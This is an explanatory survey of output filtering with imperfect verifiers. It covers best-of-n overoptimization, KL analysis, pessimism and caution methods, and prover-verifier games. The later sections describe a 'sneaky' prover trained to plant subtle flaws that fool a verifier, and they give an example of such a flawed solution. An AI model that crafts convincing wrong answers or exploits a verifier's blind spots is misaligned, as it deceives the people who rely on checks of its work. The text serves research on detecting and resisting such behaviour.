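Giving up on one problem also frees attempts for others. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. On the hardest set, giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn solved 14% of the problems, while a policy that used a related model's past success on the same problems solved 27%. The advantage remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Without past results, no policy Bae tested did better than taking turns.

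### When nothing passes

Once the retries run out, the system can abstain, escalate the problem to a person or a stronger verifier, or release an output with a warning. The best choice depends on how many of the rejected outputs are in fact correct:

$$\text{correct share of rejected outputs} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

In the invented cases this comes to 14% for the clear solutions, 54% for the scrambled ones and 0.6% for the hard problems. Abstaining is sensible on the hard problems because it discards almost no correct answers. On the scrambled solutions it would discard outputs that are more often right than wrong, so escalation makes more sense. If the system releases a scrambled solution with a warning, the warning should state that the verifier could not confirm the answer, because "probably wrong" would be false.

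Escalating problems to people is only practical if few enough problems need it. With scrambled solutions, 47% of problems have no accepted output after three draws, and 8% have none after ten. A developer can save people's time by drawing more outputs, which takes more computing time, but some of the extra accepted answers are wrong, and nobody will review them.

Researchers treat this last step differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, Stroebl and colleagues give it a score of zero, and Lu and colleagues keep the final attempt even though the verifier has rejected it. A filter that abstains can look accurate by answering only easy problems, so researchers should report the share of problems it answered alongside its precision.

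### What filtering preserves

Filtering leaves the prover's weights unchanged, so a developer who finds a flaw in the verifier can calibrate a replacement on labelled outputs and use it from the next output onward. A prover trained against the flawed verifier would keep the behaviour it learned in that training until someone retrained it.

A filter can also keep a record of every output it rejects. A developer can label a random sample of rejections and acceptances to find which correct solutions the verifier can't follow, and to re-estimate $r$ and $f$ as the questions change. A run of rejected but correct solutions would be good evidence that the prover needs to write more clearly. The record helps less with wrong outputs that pass, since these look like successes until someone checks them.

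### Learned verifiers and proof checkers

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained 21 verifiers to pick out correct programs without running the code. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 contest problems, and each verifier chose one program per problem. Choosing at random was right 15.6% of the time, and the verifiers were right between 16.6% and 24.8% of the time. Running the programs against the real tests gave 26.2%, the most that any selector could achieve with these candidates.

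The best verifier therefore captured about 87% of the possible improvement, but it had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the prover. The best 7-billion-parameter verifier captured 68%, and the best with 1.5 billion, the only size clearly weaker than the prover, captured 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so some of the differences between verifiers may be noise. On almost three quarters of the problems, all 16 programs were wrong and best-of-n still returned one, so a filter for this prover would need a way to abstain.

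The verifiers also struggled with programs that were almost right. In a separate test, Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave them lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which was correct. When the wrong programs passed no more than half of their tests, the best verifier found the correct one 88% of the time. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, it found the correct one 67% of the time, compared with 32% for guessing. These results may overstate how well the verifiers would do in real use, because their instructions guaranteed that one program was correct, and a real filter has no such guarantee. Bae found that most of the reward models tested on hard problems could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

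*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs that apply fixed rules can reject answers equivalent to the expected one, as when a rule expects 0.5 and the prover writes 1/2, while superficial cues can sway learned verifiers. Unit tests try a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

A formal proof checker, such as the one in the Lean proof system, is much stricter. The prover has to write its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests each step against the rules of logic, so the proof doesn't have to be legible to a person. If the checker is sound, $f=0$, and the precision is 100% however rarely the prover succeeds. On the hard problems in the table, with the same recall of 0.9, the filter would need about 22 draws per accepted proof. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, wrongly rejecting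 a correct solution matters less in this setting, since the prover can try again.

But most questions don't come with a formal statement to prove, and someone writing one can make a mistake. If the formal version of the earlier age problem makes Shawna five times Aliya's age instead of three times, the checker will accept a valid proof that her father is 75. A person or a learned verifier still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and either can miss the error.

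## What happens when selection relies on an imperfect verifier

Filtering is a form of optimization, even though it doesn't change the prover's weights. With enough candidates, best-of-n will keep selecting the rare mistakes that the verifier scores too highly.

Suppose a prover is right 60% of the time, and an almost perfect verifier ranks every correct solution above every ordinary mistake. However, one output in a thousand is a mistake that the verifier scores above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a correct solution whenever the candidates include at least one correct solution and none of these overrated mistakes, which happens with probability $0.999^n - 0.399^n$.

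| Candidates (n) | Accuracy | Shift in outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 97.1% | 0.64 |
| 7 | 99.1% | 1.09 |
| 16 | 98.4% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 5.91 |

Accuracy peaks at seven candidates, and with a thousand it is lower than with no filter. Accepting any output that scores above a threshold avoids this. If the threshold lets through the correct solutions and the overrated mistakes, 600 of every 601 accepted outputs are correct (99.8%), however many the prover has to write before one passes. The example favours the threshold because all the verifier's errors are at the very top of its scores.

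### How far filtering moves the outputs

The last column of the table is the KL divergence of the filtered outputs from the prover's own. To see where the numbers come from, rank the prover's possible outputs by score and give each a position $u$ from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The winner of n draws lands at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, which is small near 0 and reaches n at the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

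$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If the filter always returned an output from the very top, where selection makes outputs n times as likely, the shift would be $\ln n$. The selected output usually ranks a little lower, and the second term, which approaches 1 as n grows, corrects for that. The shift is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so adding about four nats takes more than 60 times as many candidates.

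*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound. The true shift can be much smaller when a prover writes few distinct solutions, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the shift levels off while the formula keeps rising. If a prover writes only two solutions, each half the time, a filter can at most return the same one every time, so the shift cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even with a thousand candidates.

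For a threshold, suppose the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the outputs and the system keeps drawing until one passes. Rejected outputs disappear and each accepted output becomes $1/a$ times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for every accepted output, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln a.$$

A verifier that accepts 58% of outputs, as with the clear solutions earlier, shifts the output distribution by 0.54 nats. One that accepts 14%, as on the hard problems, shifts it by 1.97 nats. Accepting only the top sixteenth shifts it by 2.77 nats, more than best-of-16 does, because the best of 16 candidates falls outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time.

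### Gold and proxy scores

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how this kind of pressure affects true quality. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the ground truth. It compared pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimized a prover against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score. The proxies correspond to our verifiers, although they score general quality rather than correctness.

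The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method, unrelated to the error rates in earlier sections. In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain falls as $d$ grows. In the reinforcement learning curve, the gain per unit falls with the logarithm of $d$, so the decline is more gradual.

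The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. The gain would disappear at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates to reach. A worse proxy has a larger $\beta$, so both points come at fewer candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it with up to 60,000 candidates, so its fit at large n was a prediction made in advance.

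One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge". With a hundred, it chose a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48). With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge. The gold model is only a larger model with its own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

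For quality to fall rather than just stop improving, the proxy's errors must get worse among unusual, high-scoring outputs. For example, a proxy might learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect that errors of this kind cause most of the decline. Ordinary noise can't explain it. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, choosing higher scores still raises quality on average, though by less than the score suggests (half as much if the noise varies as much as the quality does).

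They also tried a larger prover, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same as the smaller prover's. This is mildly reassuring for anyone filtering a strong prover, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and it seems hard to reconcile with Iyengar's finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers from stronger provers.

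### Equal KL, unequal risk

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked similar when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n ever did. In their setting, a high proxy score was about as trustworthy whether it came from training or selection, so it is too simple to call filtering safe and training dangerous.

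Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than filtering did, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. It did less damage per nat, but that does not mean training is safer.

KL divergence measures every change in the outputs, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose one solution in sixteen opens with the words "Let's see". If training makes every solution open that way, the outputs shift by 2.77 nats but the solutions are no worse. A filter that accepts only the top-scoring sixteenth of solutions also shifts the outputs by 2.77 nats. If most of those solutions are mistakes that the verifier overrated, most of what users receive is now wrong. Reinforcement learning makes many harmless changes as it raises the score, while best-of-n changes the outputs only by selecting for a higher score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization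 across methods, although it works well for comparing runs of the same method.

This also limits what a KL penalty can do in training. In their experiments, a penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How much comparison data can support

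A developer who accepts that quality peaks somewhere will want to know where. This depends on the verifier, and so partly on how much data went into training it. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026:

$$\text{gain in true quality} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

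The gain grows with the square root of $K$ or $\log M$, whichever is smaller. Here $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest shift in nats that the developer allows, and $M$ is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy.

The argument treats the quality of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting the outputs by $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even for someone who knows the quality of every answer. The data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the comparisons give no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. The most anyone can do is pick the best of the $2M$, which will be roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above average. (The second limit is somewhat lower in practice, since many of the compared answers will be irrelevant to a given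 question.)

If the law is right, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The law also implies that the divergence budget should grow in step with $\ln M$. A smaller budget leaves some of what the proxy has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The number of candidates can then increase roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, because the shift from best-of-n grows with $\ln n$.

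Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best n for each, up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, depending on the setting. The lower figures come from runs in which they reversed about a third of the comparisons to add noise.

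The evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about as well as one with it (99.0% compared with 99.2%) and did slightly better on noisy data. The fits test how the peak grows with data, but not whether the recommended divergence budget is right. Aouad and colleagues report that the law also holds for reinforcement learning, but they simulated the training by reweighting outputs that an unchanged prover had already written. The experiment therefore covers only ways of selecting outputs, and nobody has yet shown that the law holds for a prover that is learning.

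### Pessimism

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when their verifier chose among too many solutions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that helps explain it. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the verifier's mean squared error on the prover's ordinary outputs. Compare best-of-n with some better way of answering, and let $C$ measure how heavily that better way relies on outputs the prover seldom writes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short by at most

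$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

More candidates reduce the first term, the risk that none of them is good, but increase the second, the loss from the verifier's errors. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so an error on an output so rare that it hardly affects $\varepsilon^2$ can dominate the results. Even with the best choice of n, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only in line with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the smallest shortfall theoretically achievable shrinks in line with $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly.

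Under their remedy, which they call pessimism, the top-scoring candidate isn't always chosen, as it would be in best-of-n. The algorithm calculates a cutoff from the candidates' scores and ignores any candidate below it. It then returns one of the others at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. With the strength of the pessimism at a mild 0.2, the cutoff is 0.5, and the target probabilities are 62.5% for the top candidate and 37.5% for the second. If we double the strength, the cutoff drops to 0.2 and the probabilities become 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% for the top three. Since the strength is set separately from n, a developer can draw more candidates without pushing the selection further towards extreme scores.

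Huang and colleagues tried both methods on the school-maths problems in GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the prover and 8,192 candidates. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no selection.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

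Pessimism prevented the weakest reward model from doing harm but made little difference with the two best ones. Choosing a better verifier mattered far more than choosing a better selection rule. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers report results for its best strength setting but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates, well past the point where its performance began to decline with the weakest model. Many of the differences in their wider set of tests were not statistically significant.

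### Hedging and caution

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under common assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may only rise or only fall, but if it rises and then falls, it has a single peak, which is easy to search for.

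Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. The setting can be n itself or the temperature parameter $\lambda$ in a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$, every candidate is equally likely, and at a very large $\lambda$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With the four scores above and $\lambda = 5$, it returns the top candidate 70% of the time and the bottom one about 1% of the time.

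In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the scores so that the proxy was exactly right except in its top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with the same number of candidates. A developer could also avoid much of the decline in true reward by generating fewer candidates. In a more realistic test with trained proxies, tuning again found the peak in true reward where there was one. Where the proxy was always at odds with true quality, the best setting ignored the proxy.

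Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that hedging needs true scores for calibration. For a verifier of correctness, those are the same labelled outputs that a developer already needs to set a threshold. But the sample must include enough high-scoring outputs, because they determine where the peak is. In the invented example at the start of this section, a random sample of 300 outputs would contain none of the overrated mistakes about three times out of four.

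Caution, a method introduced in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), is meant to identify suspicious candidates without true scores. It trains an extra model on typical responses. When this model makes a large prediction error on a new response, the response is probably unlike anything in its training data, so the method lowers the verifier's score for it. This reverses curiosity, an older idea in reinforcement learning that rewards a system for finding situations it predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block report that caution substantially reduces the harm from large n, and prove that it improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting.

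But unusual outputs aren't always bad. If a prover normally writes scrambled solutions, as one trained only on final answers may do, then a clear solution is unusual, and a cautious selection method could penalize the output that the verifier can check. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) object more generally that pessimistic methods often stifle the search for high-quality responses.

### Is best-of-n really suboptimal?

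*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes the case against best-of-n on different grounds. Adam Block also worked on the pessimism and caution papers. Huang and colleagues measured the verifier's error as the squared difference between its score and the true reward. But multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error enormously without changing which responses best-of-n chooses. Sriraman and Block add that when people only say which of two responses is better, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists.

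Sriraman and Block measure the verifier's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two ordinary outputs. They measure success by the win rate, which is the probability that the returned output is better than a fresh one from the prover, with ties counting as half. On these measures, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, though they agree that too large an n still leads to overoptimization. Their alternative is a variant of best-of-n whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, and the pessimistic algorithm can do arbitrarily worse than this variant on the same measures.

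There is much less to dispute when answers are either right or wrong, because the win rate is then accuracy on a different scale, and Huang and colleagues' own analysis implies that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen. They suspect this is why pessimism seldom helped much in their tests, all of which graded only final answers. They think the difference might be larger if graders also checked the reasoning in proofs. For filtering school-maths answers, at least, there seems to be little reason to replace best-of-n with a more elaborate method. However, n is hard to choose, because the right value depends on the verifier's rarest errors and can differ between problems.

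### The limit on a filter's pressure

Filtering, unlike training, limits how much more likely an output can become, even when the verifier is imperfect. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and a threshold that accepts a fraction $a$ of outputs can multiply it by at most $1/a$. If the prover writes a particular convincing mistake once in a million outputs, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million.

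Training has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the prover that the last update changed. If the verifier's score is the only reward, the same mistake can eventually become the prover's usual answer. Repeatedly training the prover on a filter's choices also removes the ceiling, because each round can multiply the mistake's probability again. A filter used alone doesn't change the prover, so in the invented example, reducing n from 1,000 to 7 raises accuracy from 37% to 99% on the next batch of problems.

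## Training a prover to be checkable: procedure and results

Checkability training gives up this ceiling to try to change how the prover writes by default. It relies for protection on retraining the verifier on the mistakes that recently fooled it. Whether this leads to honest proofs or useless ones depends on the rules of the game between the two models, especially which model commits to a strategy first.

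### Who moves first

In the game that Anil and colleagues designed in 2021, each question has a yes-or-no answer. The prover sends the verifier one message, and the verifier then states a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier is rewarded for being right, while the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier that the answer is yes, whether or not it is. Both models therefore gain from a good proof when the answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier.

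Suppose the prover must fix its strategy first and the verifier then adapts to it. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes, and half the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best option is to assign yes a probability of 50% every time, which gives the prover an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to assign yes a probability of 99% when the answer is yes and 1% when it is no, the average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or 2.31. The prover therefore minimizes its loss by sending uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

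Training fails in a different way if the verifier sees the question before it chooses its strategy. The strategy then has to work only for that question, so "always say yes" is perfect whenever the answer is yes, and the verifier never needs to learn to read a proof.

Both problems disappear if the verifier has to commit to a rule before anyone sees the question. The rule has to work for every question, and the prover will respond with the best deception it allows, so the verifier's best rule is to demand evidence that the prover can't fake. Game theorists call a stable outcome in which one player commits and the other responds as well as possible a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that reaching such an equilibrium in this version of the game is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound proof-checking protocol. If the two models choose at the same time, a complete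 and sound protocol is still stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither model gains by changing its behaviour alone.

Computing how a prover would respond to every small change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and then tested whether the verifier was robust. In one task, a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign in one of the two colours. The verifier can look at only part of the grid, and the prover's task is always to convince it that the plus is blue. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it was blue, and the location of the most convincing patch when it was red.

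The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to persuade it. The verifier accepted no false claims. When they optimized the messages directly, without a prover, its precision was still 0.99. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attacks. This kind of test matters because a verifier can do well during training by recognizing an irrelevant pattern in the prover's messages for false claims, and further training can remove that pattern.

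### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models. Their verifier judges a worked solution instead of answering the question itself, and their prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Let $v$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem allows any reward $r(v,q)$ that meets two conditions:

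$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that suits the role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a higher score earns more. The verifier is rewarded for how accurately it classifies an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions.

According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they and some sneaky prover form an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. This assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions.

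The easy direction of the proof assumes that the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover then already earns the maximum, $r(1,1)$. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$, because every incorrect solution scores 0, and it would earn even less by switching to a correct solution. The verifier makes no errors, so no player can gain by changing its strategy.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium. Because the verifier commits first and could make no errors at all, it must make none on the solutions it sees. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier failed to accept a correct helpful solution, it would be making an error. So the pair is complete. Suppose some incorrect solution scored above 0. The verifier classifies the sneaky prover's current solution correctly, so that solution is either incorrect with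 a score of 0 or correct, when the sneaky prover's role is to give an incorrect one. Either way, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to the incorrect solution with the positive score. That contradicts the equilibrium, so the verifier is sound.

The proof assumes the verifier can classify solutions perfectly. Such a verifier could ignore the reasoning and compare only the final answer with the correct one, so the scrambled solution to Shawna's problem would satisfy the theorem as well as the clear one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee legible reasoning. If training makes the reasoning clearer, it is because the verifier is too weak to work out the answer alone, and the theorem doesn't account for that weakness.

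Kirchner and colleagues point out other gaps between the theorem and practice. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible solutions instead of always writing the same one, and it can represent only some of the possible functions. Training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently, so they could hope only for an approximate, local one. Training the prover and verifier in turns also doesn't fully reproduce a verifier that commits first and anticipates the prover's response. In each round, the verifier learns from deceptions that worked before but can't anticipate those that will exploit its new weaknesses.

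### One round of training

The prover and verifier in the main experiment were both from the GPT-4 family, but the prover was pretrained with about a thousand times as much compute. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and split the training problems at random into two halves. They trained the verifier on one half and the prover on the other.

Each round begins with the verifier, which learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Its score $V$ can now be any number. Training raises the value of

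$$\sigma\big(V(\text{correct}) - V(\text{incorrect})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

which is the probability that the model assigns to the right ranking. This is 0.5 if the two solutions have equal scores and 0.88 if the correct one scores two points higher. A further term keeps the scores close to zero, since adding the same amount to every score for a problem would leave the comparisons unchanged.

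In round 0, the solutions come from the starting prover. In later rounds, they come from the starting prover and the provers from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so a later verifier is trained on more varied mistakes but doesn't get more training.

The system trains the prover next, randomly choosing the helpful or the sneaky role for each problem. One model plays both roles. The only difference is that the sneaky prompt has an extra paragraph with a request for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights using a reward that combines the verifier's score with whether the solution suits the role.

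The main run ended each round once the sneaky role's wrong solutions were as convincing to the verifier as the helpful role's correct ones. (Other runs used a fixed number of steps, and Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference.) The new deceptive solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models returned to their starting weights, so only the solutions carried over. The final prover therefore had only one round of training, but against a verifier trained on the deceptions from every earlier round.

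### The reward

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the batch average. Let $k$ be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and let $h$ be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} k\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

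Kirchner and colleagues also tried a correctness-gated reward, which equals the verifier's score if the solution suits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The table shows both rewards for four solutions to Shawna's problem, with invented scores that average 1.0. The prover's four solutions are the same in each role to make the roles easy to compare.

| Solution | Score | $V'$ | Relative reward, helpful | Relative reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky |
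|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 45 (right) | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| Convincing mistake, 75 (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Scrambled, 45 (right) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 | +0.2 | −2 |
| Arithmetic slip, 36 (wrong) | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.2 |

Under the relative reward, the helpful role loses more for the correct but scrambled solution than for the convincing mistake. This breaks the theorem's rule that a solution suited to the role must always earn more than one that isn't. (The order would reverse if the mistake scored more than one point above average.) Kirchner and colleagues broke the rule deliberately so that the prover would learn to be convincing first. The gated reward follows the rule and puts correctness first, but training with it went worse. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to fool the verifier should have been rising,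 but it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Their explanation is that the gated reward lets the two roles drift into different styles. The sneaky role quickly learns to write wrong solutions but is slower to make them convincing, so they look different from the helpful ones. Since helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier can reduce its training loss by recognizing the style instead of learning to find mistakes.

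To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the relative reward, the figure came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

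This fits the explanation well, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the gated reward. The researchers had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the relative reward and reused it for the gated one, and they acknowledge that more tuning or more rounds might have helped. They also didn't show people any solutions from the gated runs.

### How weak the verifier should be

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier that small can't follow even simple reasoning, so training doesn't reward the prover for writing it. In one such run, the prover wrote a solution to Shawna's problem that opens with repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190, and concludes that someone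 paid 385 dollars.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't grow more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A strong verifier can also fill in missing steps, which would reduce the pressure on the prover to write them down. But the human judgements for this run come from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. They also can't rule out that better settings would have made training succeed with both the smallest and the largest verifier.

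The useful range was therefore observed for only one model family and one kind of problem. A developer who moves to harder problems would probably need a stronger verifier and would have to find the range again.

### What training produced

The verifier became harder to fool over five rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by freezing the verifier from each round and training new provers to attack it. These provers had only the sneaky role, so sharing weights with a helpful prover couldn't hold them back. The three attacks used the relative reward, the gated reward, and a reward based only on the verifier's score. Verifiers from round 1 onward with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

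They also gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover of the same round and checked whether the solution it ranked highest was correct. The verifiers' accuracy on this test improved over the rounds, and the prover's own rising accuracy can't explain the improvement because the numbers were kept equal. This is reasonable evidence of greater soundness, but only against the attacks they tried, which they describe as far from complete. There is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in a model family.

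The sneaky role's mistakes became subtler. In round 1, a high-scoring solution answered a question about lemonade sales with speculation about the seller's motives and relatives. By round 3, a high-scoring solution to a painting problem was sound except for one division. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons of paint instead of three, and overstated two flatmates' shares by $25 each. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, as you would expect if the flaws were shrinking to a single step.

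People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the same pilot study. The contractors' accuracy could have fallen in the later rounds just because they were tired. If practice improved their accuracy, though, the true decline was larger than the measured one.

The results for the helpful role come from the larger, better-designed study. Over the rounds, the prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the training had raised the prover's accuracy without making its solutions more or less legible to people than the starting model's. A prover trained only for correct answers did become less legible, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimized ones.

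### The legibility tax

The final prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). OpenAI says that checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

The relative reward may explain some of the loss of accuracy, since a correct solution earns −1 whenever its score is below average. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful role's accuracy also dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared weights with the sneaky role, which was learning to give wrong answers. Another likely cause is that the prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues think using a separate model to rewrite finished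 solutions might avoid much of the loss, so their estimate of it may be too high.

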